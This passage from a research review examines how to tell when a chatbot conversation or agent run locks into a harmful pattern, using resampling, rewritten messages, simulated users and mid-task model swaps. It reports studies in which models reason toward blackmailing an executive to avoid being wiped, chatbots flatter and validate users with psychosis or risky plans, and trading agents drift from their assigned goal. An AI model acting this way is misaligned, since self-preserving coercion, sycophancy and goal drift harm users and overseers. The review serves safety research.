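The formula leaves out replacements that mean much the same as the original, because the researcher learns little from them about what happens without it. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's risky investment plan, and 80 of 100 continuations after that reply show the pattern. The researcher resamples the reply 100 times. Sixty of the new replies also praise the plan, and 48 of these lead to the pattern. The other 40 are cooler, and 12 of these lead to it. If all the new replies count, the rate falls from 80% to 60%, a divergence of about 0.10. If only the cooler ones count, it falls to 30%, a divergence of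 about 0.58. The smaller divergence depends on how often the chatbot praises the plan as well as on the effect of the praise.

Bogdan and colleagues treated two sentences as different if their similarity score was below 0.8, the median in their data. They warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ. The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a reply encourages the pattern or prevents it. For a pattern that is either present or absent, the plain difference, here 50 percentage points, is easier to interpret.

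Sentences in which the model made a plan or had second thoughts mattered more than those in which it calculated. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Stopping the model there and demanding an answer would not have shown this effect, because the model had yet to do the calculations that the decision led to. The effect of a reply in a conversation may likewise take several more exchanges to show, which is a good reason not to make the horizon too short.

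Excluding similar replacements affects only the next sentence, and a model may return to the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured a sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to remove its content before it stopped reappearing. They resampled from the sentence, searched the new text for the closest match to the original, and resampled again from there if the match was close enough.

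They applied this to a test in which a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They used 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models from 2025. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after about one to four removals. Removing them completely hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Plans to make a threat were harder to remove and affected the outcome more. The simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence similar scores.

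The same procedure could test a chatbot's flattery. If a researcher replaces the praise in one exchange with a neutral reply and the chatbot praises the plan again in the next, removing that one reply would not have helped. But high resilience in a single chatbot is not yet lock-in. Comparing only the continuations in which an idea never returns is also a problem, because in some of them the conversation may have moved to another subject, which would remove both the praise and the pattern without either causing the other.

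### The model's own words and borrowed ones

Researchers can also insert a sentence instead of removing one. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage a model from blackmail, and from whistleblowing in a related scenario, by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or hesitation. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another run. They compared these insertions with sentences the model produced at the same point, which they obtained by sampling many possible next sentences and keeping those with the intended meaning.

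The borrowed sentences changed the outcome very little on average. The resampled ones had a much larger effect, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as if nothing had been added after about a quarter of the borrowed insertions and 11% of the resampled ones. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) suggest in their slides on *Thought Branches* that the model treats borrowed text as "not me" or "not relevant" and then ignores or overwrites it.

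Sentences that the same model wrote in a different run were also ineffective, so authorship alone doesn't explain this result. The model's only input is the text, so the difference must come from the wording. A sentence sampled in place can address the particular plan under discussion. For example, "However, that's speculative", just after a far-fetched idea, is a more pointed objection than a general "But I'm not sure".

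In mathematics, the contrast was weaker and partly reversed. The model ignored 32% of the resampled sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones, and the handwritten ones changed its approach more often. Macar and colleagues think corrections in mathematics may depend less on context.

If a new chatbot also gives less weight to text it didn't write, recurrence rates after a swap will be too low, and the researcher might miss a real lock-in. Still, eight consistent replies are very different from one stray sentence, and experiments in which a model inherits another model's whole prefix are better evidence of whether this happens.

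### A hint with no turning point

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues removed a misleading hint but kept the reasoning that the model had written after seeing it. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the text off after each sentence in turn, placed each opening part under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

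The hint could now act only through the sentences it had influenced. This resembles replacing an insistent user while keeping the transcript. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers kept more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a second thought, 30% less often. The 2026 conference abstract of *Thought Branches* describes "smooth and cumulative influences rather than single-step pivots".

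A conversation could work the same way, with each reply slightly warmer than it would have been and no single reply responsible for the result. The definition would still give a lock-in turn. Suppose the recurrence rate starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 with every exchange, for every pair. It first exceeds 0.5 at exchange 9 and 0.8 at exchange 15, so the lock-in turn depends heavily on the threshold. If the rate instead jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at exchange 9, both thresholds give exchange 9. Reporting the lock-in turn at two thresholds would help readers tell a sudden change from a slow one.

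The evidence for gradual influence has limits. All 40 texts ended in the hinted answer, so the curves had to rise by the end, and only their shape is informative. Averages over many texts can look smooth even if each text has a jump in a different place, although the curves Macar and colleagues plotted for single texts were mostly gradual too. The experiment also used just one small model. The examples of the actress and the base-16 number show that sudden turns happen as well, so a study of conversations has to allow for both gradual and sudden changes.

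Gradual influence is hard to measure in any one text because each sentence changes the rate so little. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, ran just one continuation from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by about 1 to 7.5 percentage points for most résumés. A researcher with thousands of dialogues could pool flattering replies in the same way. This would show which kinds of reply matter in general, but it could not find the lock-in turn of a particular conversation.

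### Pivotal moments in crisis counselling

Only one of these studies used conversations between people. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, analysed sessions from Crisis Text Line, an American service where people in distress exchange text messages with counsellors. The outcome was whether the person abandoned the session before it was over. A moment is pivotal if this outcome depends heavily on what the counsellor says next:

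PIV(k) = variance, over possible next replies u, of P(outcome, given the first k messages and u).

Here k counts messages instead of exchanges. Before each counsellor reply, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 10,000 sessions wrote ten possible replies. A forecaster, a smaller model trained on another 5,000 sessions, then estimated the chance that the person would leave after each one. It was right 73% of the time on data where guessing would be right half the time.

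The main analysis covered 1,000 sessions, half of them abandoned and half rated helpful by the person in distress. Nguyen and colleagues compared the 10% of moments with the highest variance to the 10% with the lowest. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the high-variance moments and 94.5 seconds at the low-variance ones, although their replies were about equally long. They showed no clear delay at moments when the simulated replies simply differed most in meaning. One of the researchers judged 20 pairs of moments, and those judgements matched the measure on 16.

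The delay is some evidence that the measure identifies moments that counsellors find difficult. It is weaker evidence that the outcome is still undecided at those moments, since a distressing message could slow a counsellor down even if the outcome were already settled.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the more pivotal the moment, the more the forecast changed after the counsellor's actual reply, improving in successful sessions and worsening in abandoned ones. This doesn't prove that good counsellors make the most of pivotal moments, because the selection effect described earlier would produce the same result. Suppose the chance of a good ending is 0.5 and its variance over the next step is 0.04. With an accurate forecaster, the chance will rise by an average of 0.08 in sessions that end well and fall by 0.08 in those that end badly, even if counsellors choose their replies at random.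 With a variance of 0.0025, the changes are only 0.005. The researchers say they have not shown that the counsellors' replies were the cause.

### An open outcome and a settled one

A pivotal moment has high variance, meaning that different replies lead to different endings. This is roughly the opposite of lock-in, after which nearly every reply leads to the same ending. But low variance alone doesn't show that a pattern is locked in, as these invented forecasts for ten possible replies show.

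| Chance of the pattern after each reply | Average | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.2, five at 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.09 | The next reply matters a great deal |
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Uncertain, but the next reply makes no difference |
| All at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | The pattern is unlikely whatever the reply |
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | The pattern is likely whatever the reply |
| Eight at 1, two at 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | Usually lost, but two replies avoid the pattern |

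Only the fourth row resembles lock-in. Real low-variance moments were just as mixed, including thanks near the end of successful sessions and resignation late in abandoned ones, such as "I already tried everything, okay?" By contrast, the message "I'm not sure what to do anymore", sent earlier in a session, was highly pivotal.

The average in the last row is as high as the threshold in the neighbour example, yet the next reply matters more than in the first row. The variance cannot exceed average × (1 − average), which is 0.16 at an average of 0.8 but less than 0.02 at 0.98. A very high recurrence rate therefore leaves little room for the next reply to break the pattern, while a rate just above 0.8 leaves plenty.

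To separate these cases, a researcher could sample ten first replies and run ten continuations from each. Part of the variance between the ten rates would be noise. Even if the true rate after every reply is 0.5, rates based on ten continuations will have a variance of about 0.025, which the researcher has to subtract before concluding that the reply matters.

Nguyen and colleagues used a forecast instead of generating continuations. Their method needed little enough computation to run during a live session, and it avoided simulating a person in crisis for the rest of the conversation. But the forecaster learned what usually happens next from past sessions, with the counsellors and people in distress who took part in them. It can't predict what would happen if a particular new counsellor took over, so it can't replace a participant swap. It may also miss a difference between two replies that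 would become obvious three messages later. And because the method produces no continuations, researchers can't read how a conversation recovered.

### When repeated runs converge

It might be possible to see a pattern settling inside the model before it appears in the text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this idea on agents, which are models that act in several steps, in this case by searching for documents to answer a question. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, ten times on each of 100 questions. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the network computes from everything it has read so far. They then measured how similar these lists were across the ten runs:

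similarity = the average, over all pairs of runs, of the cosine between their hidden states.

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta call high similarity representational commitment. At the fourth step, questions with more similar hidden states tended to have runs that varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. A step here is one thought, one action and its result, not an exchange. The researchers found this result by searching 55 combinations of step and network layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for that search, and two other models from 2024 showed the same tendency.

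Much of the similarity came from what the agents had read. Overlap between the documents they retrieved predicted the variation better (correlation −0.63), and the hidden states added almost nothing once the analysis controlled for the full text of those documents. On the harder half of the questions, the relationship disappeared (correlation −0.02).

The agents converged both when they were right and when they were wrong. The average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions they nearly always answered correctly and 0.932 for the 21 they kept answering with the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Ten runs can agree because the evidence is clear or because all ten contain the same early mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that always talks the man out of his mathematical discovery would converge as strongly as one that always encourages him, and only a judge who reads the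 replies can tell which is which.

After the third step, Mehta and Datta also told the agents to commit to a strategy. This instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral filler of the same length, but it did not improve accuracy. The filler alone raised the similarity between hidden states from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the agents' behaviour more consistent, so shared text is apparently enough to make them similar.

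This is a serious problem for branch-point continuation, because all runs of the same model have the same hidden state at the branch point, whether or not a pattern has locked in. Similarity could become informative only after several new exchanges. It also can't be compared directly between different models, because each network has its own internal coordinates.

Monitoring unfinished runs might still save some work. A monitor that used only three unfinished runs could distinguish stable questions from variable ones with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all ten runs, the best score was 0.97 on a test that left out the middling questions and 0.85 on one that included them. If conversations behave similarly, a researcher could run a few short continuations from every branch point, then run long ones only where the short ones still diverge and at a sample of the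 remaining points, to check what those have converged on.

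## Simulated conversations: changing a message and replacing the user

Nguyen and colleagues avoided simulating a person in crisis by using a forecast. In their SIM-VAIL framework, Weilnhammer and colleagues let a language model play the user throughout, so they could cut a conversation off, change one message and see what happened over the next five exchanges.

### The SIM-VAIL conversations

The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in conversations with nine chatbots, all of which now have successors: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B.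 They ran each combination of profile and chatbot three times, producing 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way. The median length was eight exchanges.

The simulated users were instructed to stay in character but also to draw the chatbot into a safety failure. They therefore don't represent an average sample of people in distress, and the results describe chatbots under deliberate pressure.

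A judge model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as conversations went on and were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania. Simulated users who wanted the same six things but had no mental-health problem received less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores of the nine chatbots and Grok 4 the highest.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the conversations into four types. In the first, risk stayed low. In the second, it built up gradually. In the third, it rose after the first exchange and remained high. In the fourth, recovery, it rose and then fell. The types are not clearly separated. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no separation, four groups scored 0.32, hardly better than three (0.31) or five (0.29).

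The type with an early rise looks more like a tendency than lock-in, since one exchange leaves little history to cause anything.

### Rewriting one message

For the branching experiments, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and had at least one exchange after it. This reply came anywhere from exchange 1 to exchange 8. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two such conversations. The methods section gives 518 eligible conversations, 72% of the other eight chatbots' total, but the figure with the results gives 482, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

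In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the user message that came just before the concerning reply to make it less insistent, and the chatbot answered both the original and the rewrite. In the second experiment, the user's message stayed the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the concerning reply to make it safer. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued the conversation for five exchanges from each version of the reply.

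Rewriting the user's message lowered the score of the chatbot's new reply by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations (paired t = −38.3, 482 pairs). Rewriting the chatbot's message lowered the score of its next reply by about 0.4 standard deviations (t = −9.3). Over all five later exchanges, the branch effect was −0.41 points on the ten-point scale, and it did not fade significantly.

The first experiment measured the reply directly after the changed message. In the second, the simulated user, still instructed to provoke a failure, wrote another message before the chatbot replied. The results therefore don't show that the user's words matter four times as much as the chatbot's.

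The lack of significant fading is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The estimated fading was 0.031 points per exchange, which would shrink a gap of 0.41 to about 0.29 over four exchanges. More importantly, 0.41 points is a small improvement for conversations that had just reached 7 or more. Every conversation may have improved slightly, or 8% may have improved by five points while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, a safer reply would occasionally rescue a conversation completely. A recurrence rate would distinguish these cases.

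### What the matched branch controls for

The researchers generated a new reply to the original user message for comparison, even though the saved conversation already contained one. They had chosen the saved reply for its high score, and part of that score was luck. Suppose a chatbot's replies at some point score 4 or 8 with equal probability. A cut-off of 7 selects only the conversations with an 8, but new replies to the same message will average 6. Even a rewritten message that made no difference would therefore seem to lower the score by two points on average when compared with the saved reply. Comparing new replies to both the original and rewritten messages removes this error.

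In the second experiment, the matched branch also controls for time. Both branches are the same length and use the same instructions for the simulated user, so a general drift towards riskier replies would affect them equally.

The comparison doesn't control for authorship, because the chatbot wrote the concerning reply and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the safer one. A third branch, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded the concerning reply without making it safer, could separate the effect of the content from the effect of the author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user and scored the later exchanges, so any peculiarity in how it writes or judges could affect the result at several points.

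### Why one branch point cannot locate lock-in

The experiments show that change was still possible, on average, when the first seriously concerning reply appeared. But each conversation has only one branch point, so the experiments can't show when change became harder. A conversation that still responds to a rewrite at exchange 4 may no longer do so at exchange 7. The researchers also chose every branch point by the pattern's first appearance, which a search for the lock-in turn has to distinguish from the point where the pattern locks in.

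They also changed the text and kept the participants, whereas lock-in concerns what happens when the text stays the same and a different participant continues. A safer reply might rescue a conversation even though none of the available chatbots would have written it from the same prefix. A rewrite might also fail where a different chatbot would have succeeded, because the original chatbot returns to its old behaviour in the next exchange.

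### Where clinicians would put the cut-off

The position of each branch point depends on the judge's scores. To check these scores, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors in the UK and the US to rate 375 single exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at r = 0.49. Doctors who rated the same exchange agreed less with each other, at r = 0.41. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, also scored whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement).

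The judge therefore agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does, but that is a low standard. If the doctors' disagreements are independent noise, the judge's correlation with the average of many doctors would be about 0.49/√0.41 = 0.77. The judge would then be a fairly good guide to which replies are worse.

It is a much less certain guide to when a conversation crosses a threshold. Before computing the correlations, the researchers subtracted each doctor's own average, because some doctors rate more harshly than others. The correlations therefore show agreement about the order of the replies, but not that a reply the judge scores 7 would also get a 7 from a doctor. In a conversation that escalates gradually, another rater could easily put the first serious failure an exchange or two earlier or later. Such shifts matter little in an average over hundreds of conversations, but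 they make the lock-in turn for a single conversation unreliable, so a study needs the judge's error rates at the cut-off it uses.

Participant swaps also require checking whether the replacement chatbot is the judge. If it is, the swap could seem to help when nothing has improved. Four of the tested chatbots also served as judges, and each scored its own replies on average 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, which is more than twice the branch effect of 0.41.

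### Four ways to replace a user

SIM-VAIL never replaced the user. A study that does so has at least four options, and "whoever continues" means something different for each.

The simplest replacement is a simulated user that reads the prefix and continues in the same spirit. If the pattern returns with every chatbot tested, changing the chatbot doesn't help while the user goes on as before, but the researcher learns little about what would happen with other users.

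A simulated user with a different disposition provides a stronger test. In the prime-number conversation, a sceptical user might ask how a mathematician would check the claim. If the chatbot still insists that the man has made a discovery, the history and the chatbot's own tendency are enough to produce the pattern despite some resistance from the user. But the chatbot receives all the user's messages under the same label, so it responds as if the same man had believed in his discovery for nine exchanges and then begun to doubt it.

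The third option is a fixed neutral message, such as "What should I do next?", sent word for word from every branch point and to every chatbot. Any difference between the replies must then come from the chatbot, the prefix or chance. With this option, "whoever continues" means "even if nobody pushes". However, a fixed message stops fitting the conversation after one or two exchanges, and it may not stay neutral. After a reply about surveillance by a neighbour, "What should I do next?" implies that the surveillance is real.

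Finally, another human could read the prefix and take over. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, show that this is practical on a fairly large scale, having had 451 participants play airline and retail customers in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated customer. A newcomer would react as a person does, but would not have lived through the first nine exchanges and would not believe in the discovery. It would also be hard to justify asking someone vulnerable to delusions to take part. If the pattern returned even with newcomers, that would be strong evidence about the chatbot and the text, but no evidence that the original man could not have changed his mind.

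The set of pairs should therefore include more than one kind of replacement, with results reported separately for each. Pooling the results would hide the difference between conversations that go wrong under continued pressure and those that go wrong without any.

### How a simulated user can create lock-in

One weakness of the first option is that a language model may follow nine excited messages with an excited tenth simply because it continues text in the style it is given. Every chatbot then faces the same excited user, and the pattern may return with all of them even if the history influences none of them.

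There is good evidence that models copy style in this way. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 the beginnings of conversations between people and had them take over from one speaker. They compared each new message with what the person had actually said. In 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. In 62.5%, it matched the length of the previous message more closely. Models trained to follow instructions usually copied less than those without this training.

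Real conversations with chatbots show a similar imbalance. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured

convergence = P(reply contains a word, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains the word).

For common nouns in English, the average was 0.44 for the chatbots and 0.14 for the users. Users adapted to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other. The chatbots' average may be higher partly because their replies are longer and have more room for repeated words. These averages also measure wording, and repeating someone's nouns doesn't require adopting their beliefs. Still, a language model put in the user's place imitates the other speaker's wording more than a real user would.

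Suppose a chatbot produces the pattern in 85% of continuations that start with an excited message and 10% of those that start with a calm one, regardless of the earlier conversation. If the simulated user starts excitedly 10% of the time in a fresh conversation, the recurrence rate is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.175. After eight exchanges of excited text, the simulated user starts excitedly 95% of the time, and the rate rises to about 0.81, which would count as lock-in under the thresholds from the neighbour example. But if the real man would have been excited only half the time by then, the true rate is 0.475.

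The saved dialogue contains the real user's next message for every branch point except the last, so the researcher can compare these messages with the simulated users' first messages. If the simulated ones are consistently more excited, the simulated users are probably adding to the pattern. The researcher could also show the simulated user only a description of the man and the chatbot's latest reply. A sharp drop in the recurrence rate would suggest that the simulated user had been copying the tone of the earlier messages, though the drop could also be due to the loss of information it needed.

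### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. But a message can sound human even if this user would not have written it next.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this with about 1,900 real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students. At each student turn, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one. GPT-4.1, given simple instructions to act like a student, matched the student's type of action (for example, giving an answer or asking for help) 50% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 68% after training on conversations from the same collection.

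Neither model could reliably reproduce a particular student's mistakes. When the real student's answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 made the same error 2% of the time and the trained model 5%. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 matched the error only 19% of the time. The models with instructions alone also gave too many correct answers, and all the models wrote in much the same way for every student. A perfect score is impossible, since a real student might answer differently on another day. But the results suggest that a model given a description of the man with the prime numbers would simulate a plausible enthusiast without reproducing his particular responses.

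For branch-point continuation, how a simulated user reacts to the chatbot matters more than the simulated user's exact words. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several models wrote the user's next message, and a language-model judge counted how often real and simulated users disputed the reply or insisted on their view.

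| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with the user. Whether the chatbot agreed affected how often Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back about as much as it did for real users, though both models pushed back far more often overall. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, but the real users' rates in those were almost the same as in the full set.

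GPT-6 Luna's replies depended most on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a judge model rated false, real users objected 12% of the time and GPT-6 Luna objected 58% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

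This is a serious problem for research on delusions, and it works against the copying effect. If the chatbot tells the simulated man that he has made a great discovery, he may well reply that the result is already known. The conversation then recovers for a reason that wouldn't exist with a real user, and the researcher could miss a real lock-in. Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. On a smaller sample, the rate at which it objected to endorsements of false beliefs fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. The gap is too large to ignore, even though no human labelled the messages for this study and the table omits real users who left instead of replying.

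Errors may also build up as a simulated conversation continues. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares human and simulated users over several turns. The simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to respond to, and their sycophancy kept growing, while real users' sycophancy rose only gently. In the human conversations, flattery by one side led to more flattery by the other, but in the simulated ones, the model became less sycophantic after its user became more so. Such a simulation lacks half of the feedback loop that might cause a real conversation to lock in.

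Simulating only a few turns after the branch point limits the loss of realism, because most of each conversation is then real. But the fresh conversations used to control for length are simulated from start to finish, so they will be the least realistic part of the study.

Simulated users are also more agreeable than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven user simulators with the real users in about 1,000 conversations. The simulated users gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. Zhou and colleagues found that when a chatbot made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object.

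Real people also tend to leave a conversation sooner than simulated users do. In a comparison with WildChat, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports an average length of 4.3 turns for real conversations and 6.5 to 8.6 for simulated users that had instructions but no limit on length. The real man might have ended some of his conversations by closing the browser window after an unenthusiastic reply. A simulated user stays, repeats the claim and gives the chatbot another chance to agree, which raises the recurrence rate.

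Using a newer or more capable model doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators on how closely they resembled the human customers. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. General ability did not reliably predict the score, except among GPT models. Training on human messages doesn't always help either. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, scored only 62.0, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary chats rather than customer service conversations.

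The most encouraging result comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which uses 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulated users with detailed profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles ranked chatbots much as humans did (rank correlation 0.7), so they can help determine which of two chatbots does better. Finding a lock-in turn also requires accurate rates, because it depends on whether a rate exceeds 0.8. A simulator that is too agreeable or too argumentative can move every rate across that threshold without changing the chatbots' order.

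### When two models talk to each other

A simulated user is a language model with its own tendencies, so a simulated conversation is between two models. Besides their debates between copies of one model, Ko and Geiping ran debates between different models. Their main comparison covered seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Nemotron 3 Nano. In each debate, one model defended a position on one of the 20 topics and the other attacked it. The debates lasted 20 turns, which aren't exchanges in the sense used here because neither side is a user.

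For each topic, Ko and Geiping took a model's closing reply against its own copy (self-play), as a list of 384 numbers, for its end state. They then measured how far the model's closing reply against a different partner had moved towards that partner's end state:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|².

Here a is the model's own end state, b is the partner's, and m is the model's closing reply in the mixed debate. The dot multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards the partner, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction.

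Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Claude Haiku 4.5 was therefore the least influenced by its partners. It also influenced them, and they began to comment more on the conversation itself, as it often did. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash made their partners more flattering. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less reliable because the published table of pairs includes it with only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

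The pull also doesn't measure the models' sideways movement, which averaged 0.73 to 0.89 times the distance between the two end states. In mixed debates, the closing replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the self-play end states, but this ranged from 68% for the two GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One test for separate end states is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between two models' closing replies by the spread of one model's replies, and took any result above 1 as a sign of separation. But this ratio is always at least 1, because the distance between two groups of points includes the spread within each group. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the eight models tested scored below 2. Better evidence comes from repeated runs of selected debates, which ended in similar places each time.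 The models also drifted apart when they had no position to defend.

These results suggest that simulated users create another way to mistake a tendency for lock-in. If the model playing the user strongly tends to steer conversations toward one ending, it could lead several different chatbots there. The pattern would persist across chatbots even though the simulated user caused it. Changing both the model that plays the user and its instructions would reveal this.

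The end states are tendencies, because the models reach them from a fresh start, so the ceiling for fresh conversations excludes them. The mixed debates can't show lock-in either, because the two models were paired from the first turn and neither had to continue a history that someone else had written.

A small change to the experiment would test for this. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 could debate for ten turns before GPT-4o mini replaces one of them. If GPT-4o mini ends up where it does after debating Claude Haiku 4.5 from the start, the first ten turns made no lasting difference. If it ends up closer to Claude Haiku 4.5's end state, the inherited turns probably added to the partner's influence. Moving the swap to turn 5 or turn 15 would then show how that effect grows.

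## Handing a task to another model partway through

Nobody seems to have swapped models midway through those debates, but several studies have done so with agents working towards a goal over many steps. Agents suit this kind of experiment because a program can often score their actions, without a judge or a simulated person. The difficulty is that the new model takes over a half-finished job as well as a transcript.

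### A fund manager that drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that keeps to its goal when working alone also does so after taking over from one that drifted. They used a stock-trading simulation from *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift by Arike, Donoway and colleagues. The model manages an investment fund, and its instructions are to maximise profits and ignore carbon emissions. At each three-month step, it receives money and accurate growth forecasts, then buys and sells stocks. News reports and emails criticise the fund's environmental record, but none orders a change of goal. If the model starts buying greener stocks, further messages praise the new direction.

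Drift at step t is

drift(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget.

Drift is 0 when all the money fits the goal and 1 when all of it conflicts with the goal. For a fully invested fund, drift is the share of money in the wrong stocks. With 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones, it is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

The researchers first ran each model alone for 30 steps, with ten random seeds that set the stocks on offer and the messages. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, drifted, but seven newer models, all of which now have successors, showed almost no drift: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning.

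They then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps under the same kind of pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the profit goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully. Most models' results varied a lot between runs.

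Qwen3-235B was among the models that inherited the most drift, which a simpler test would not have predicted. When Menon and colleagues put contradictory goals in the system prompt and the first user message, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family.

The experiment shows that a model that behaves well from a fresh start may still behave badly after a takeover. But every takeover under pressure began from the same saved run, so the ten seeds varied only what happened afterwards. The solo runs also stopped at step 30, while the takeovers covered steps 31 to 40, so a strict comparison would need solo runs of 40 steps. And the new models inherited messages praising the green purchases, which a model that never drifted would not have received. A researcher could test how much the praise matters by removing it from the saved run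 and keeping the purchases.

### Longer histories and unsold shares

In another version, the agent was instructed to minimise emissions until the fund reached a target, then maximise profits. The first phase lasted either 16 or 32 steps. GPT-4o mini completed it and continued for ten more steps before a newer model took over for another ten. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently returned to zero drift. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did, and most models drifted more than after the shorter one.

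Most of the new models knew that they should now pursue profits and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the green stocks they had inherited. This result may therefore not show that a longer history influences a model more strongly, even though it appears to.

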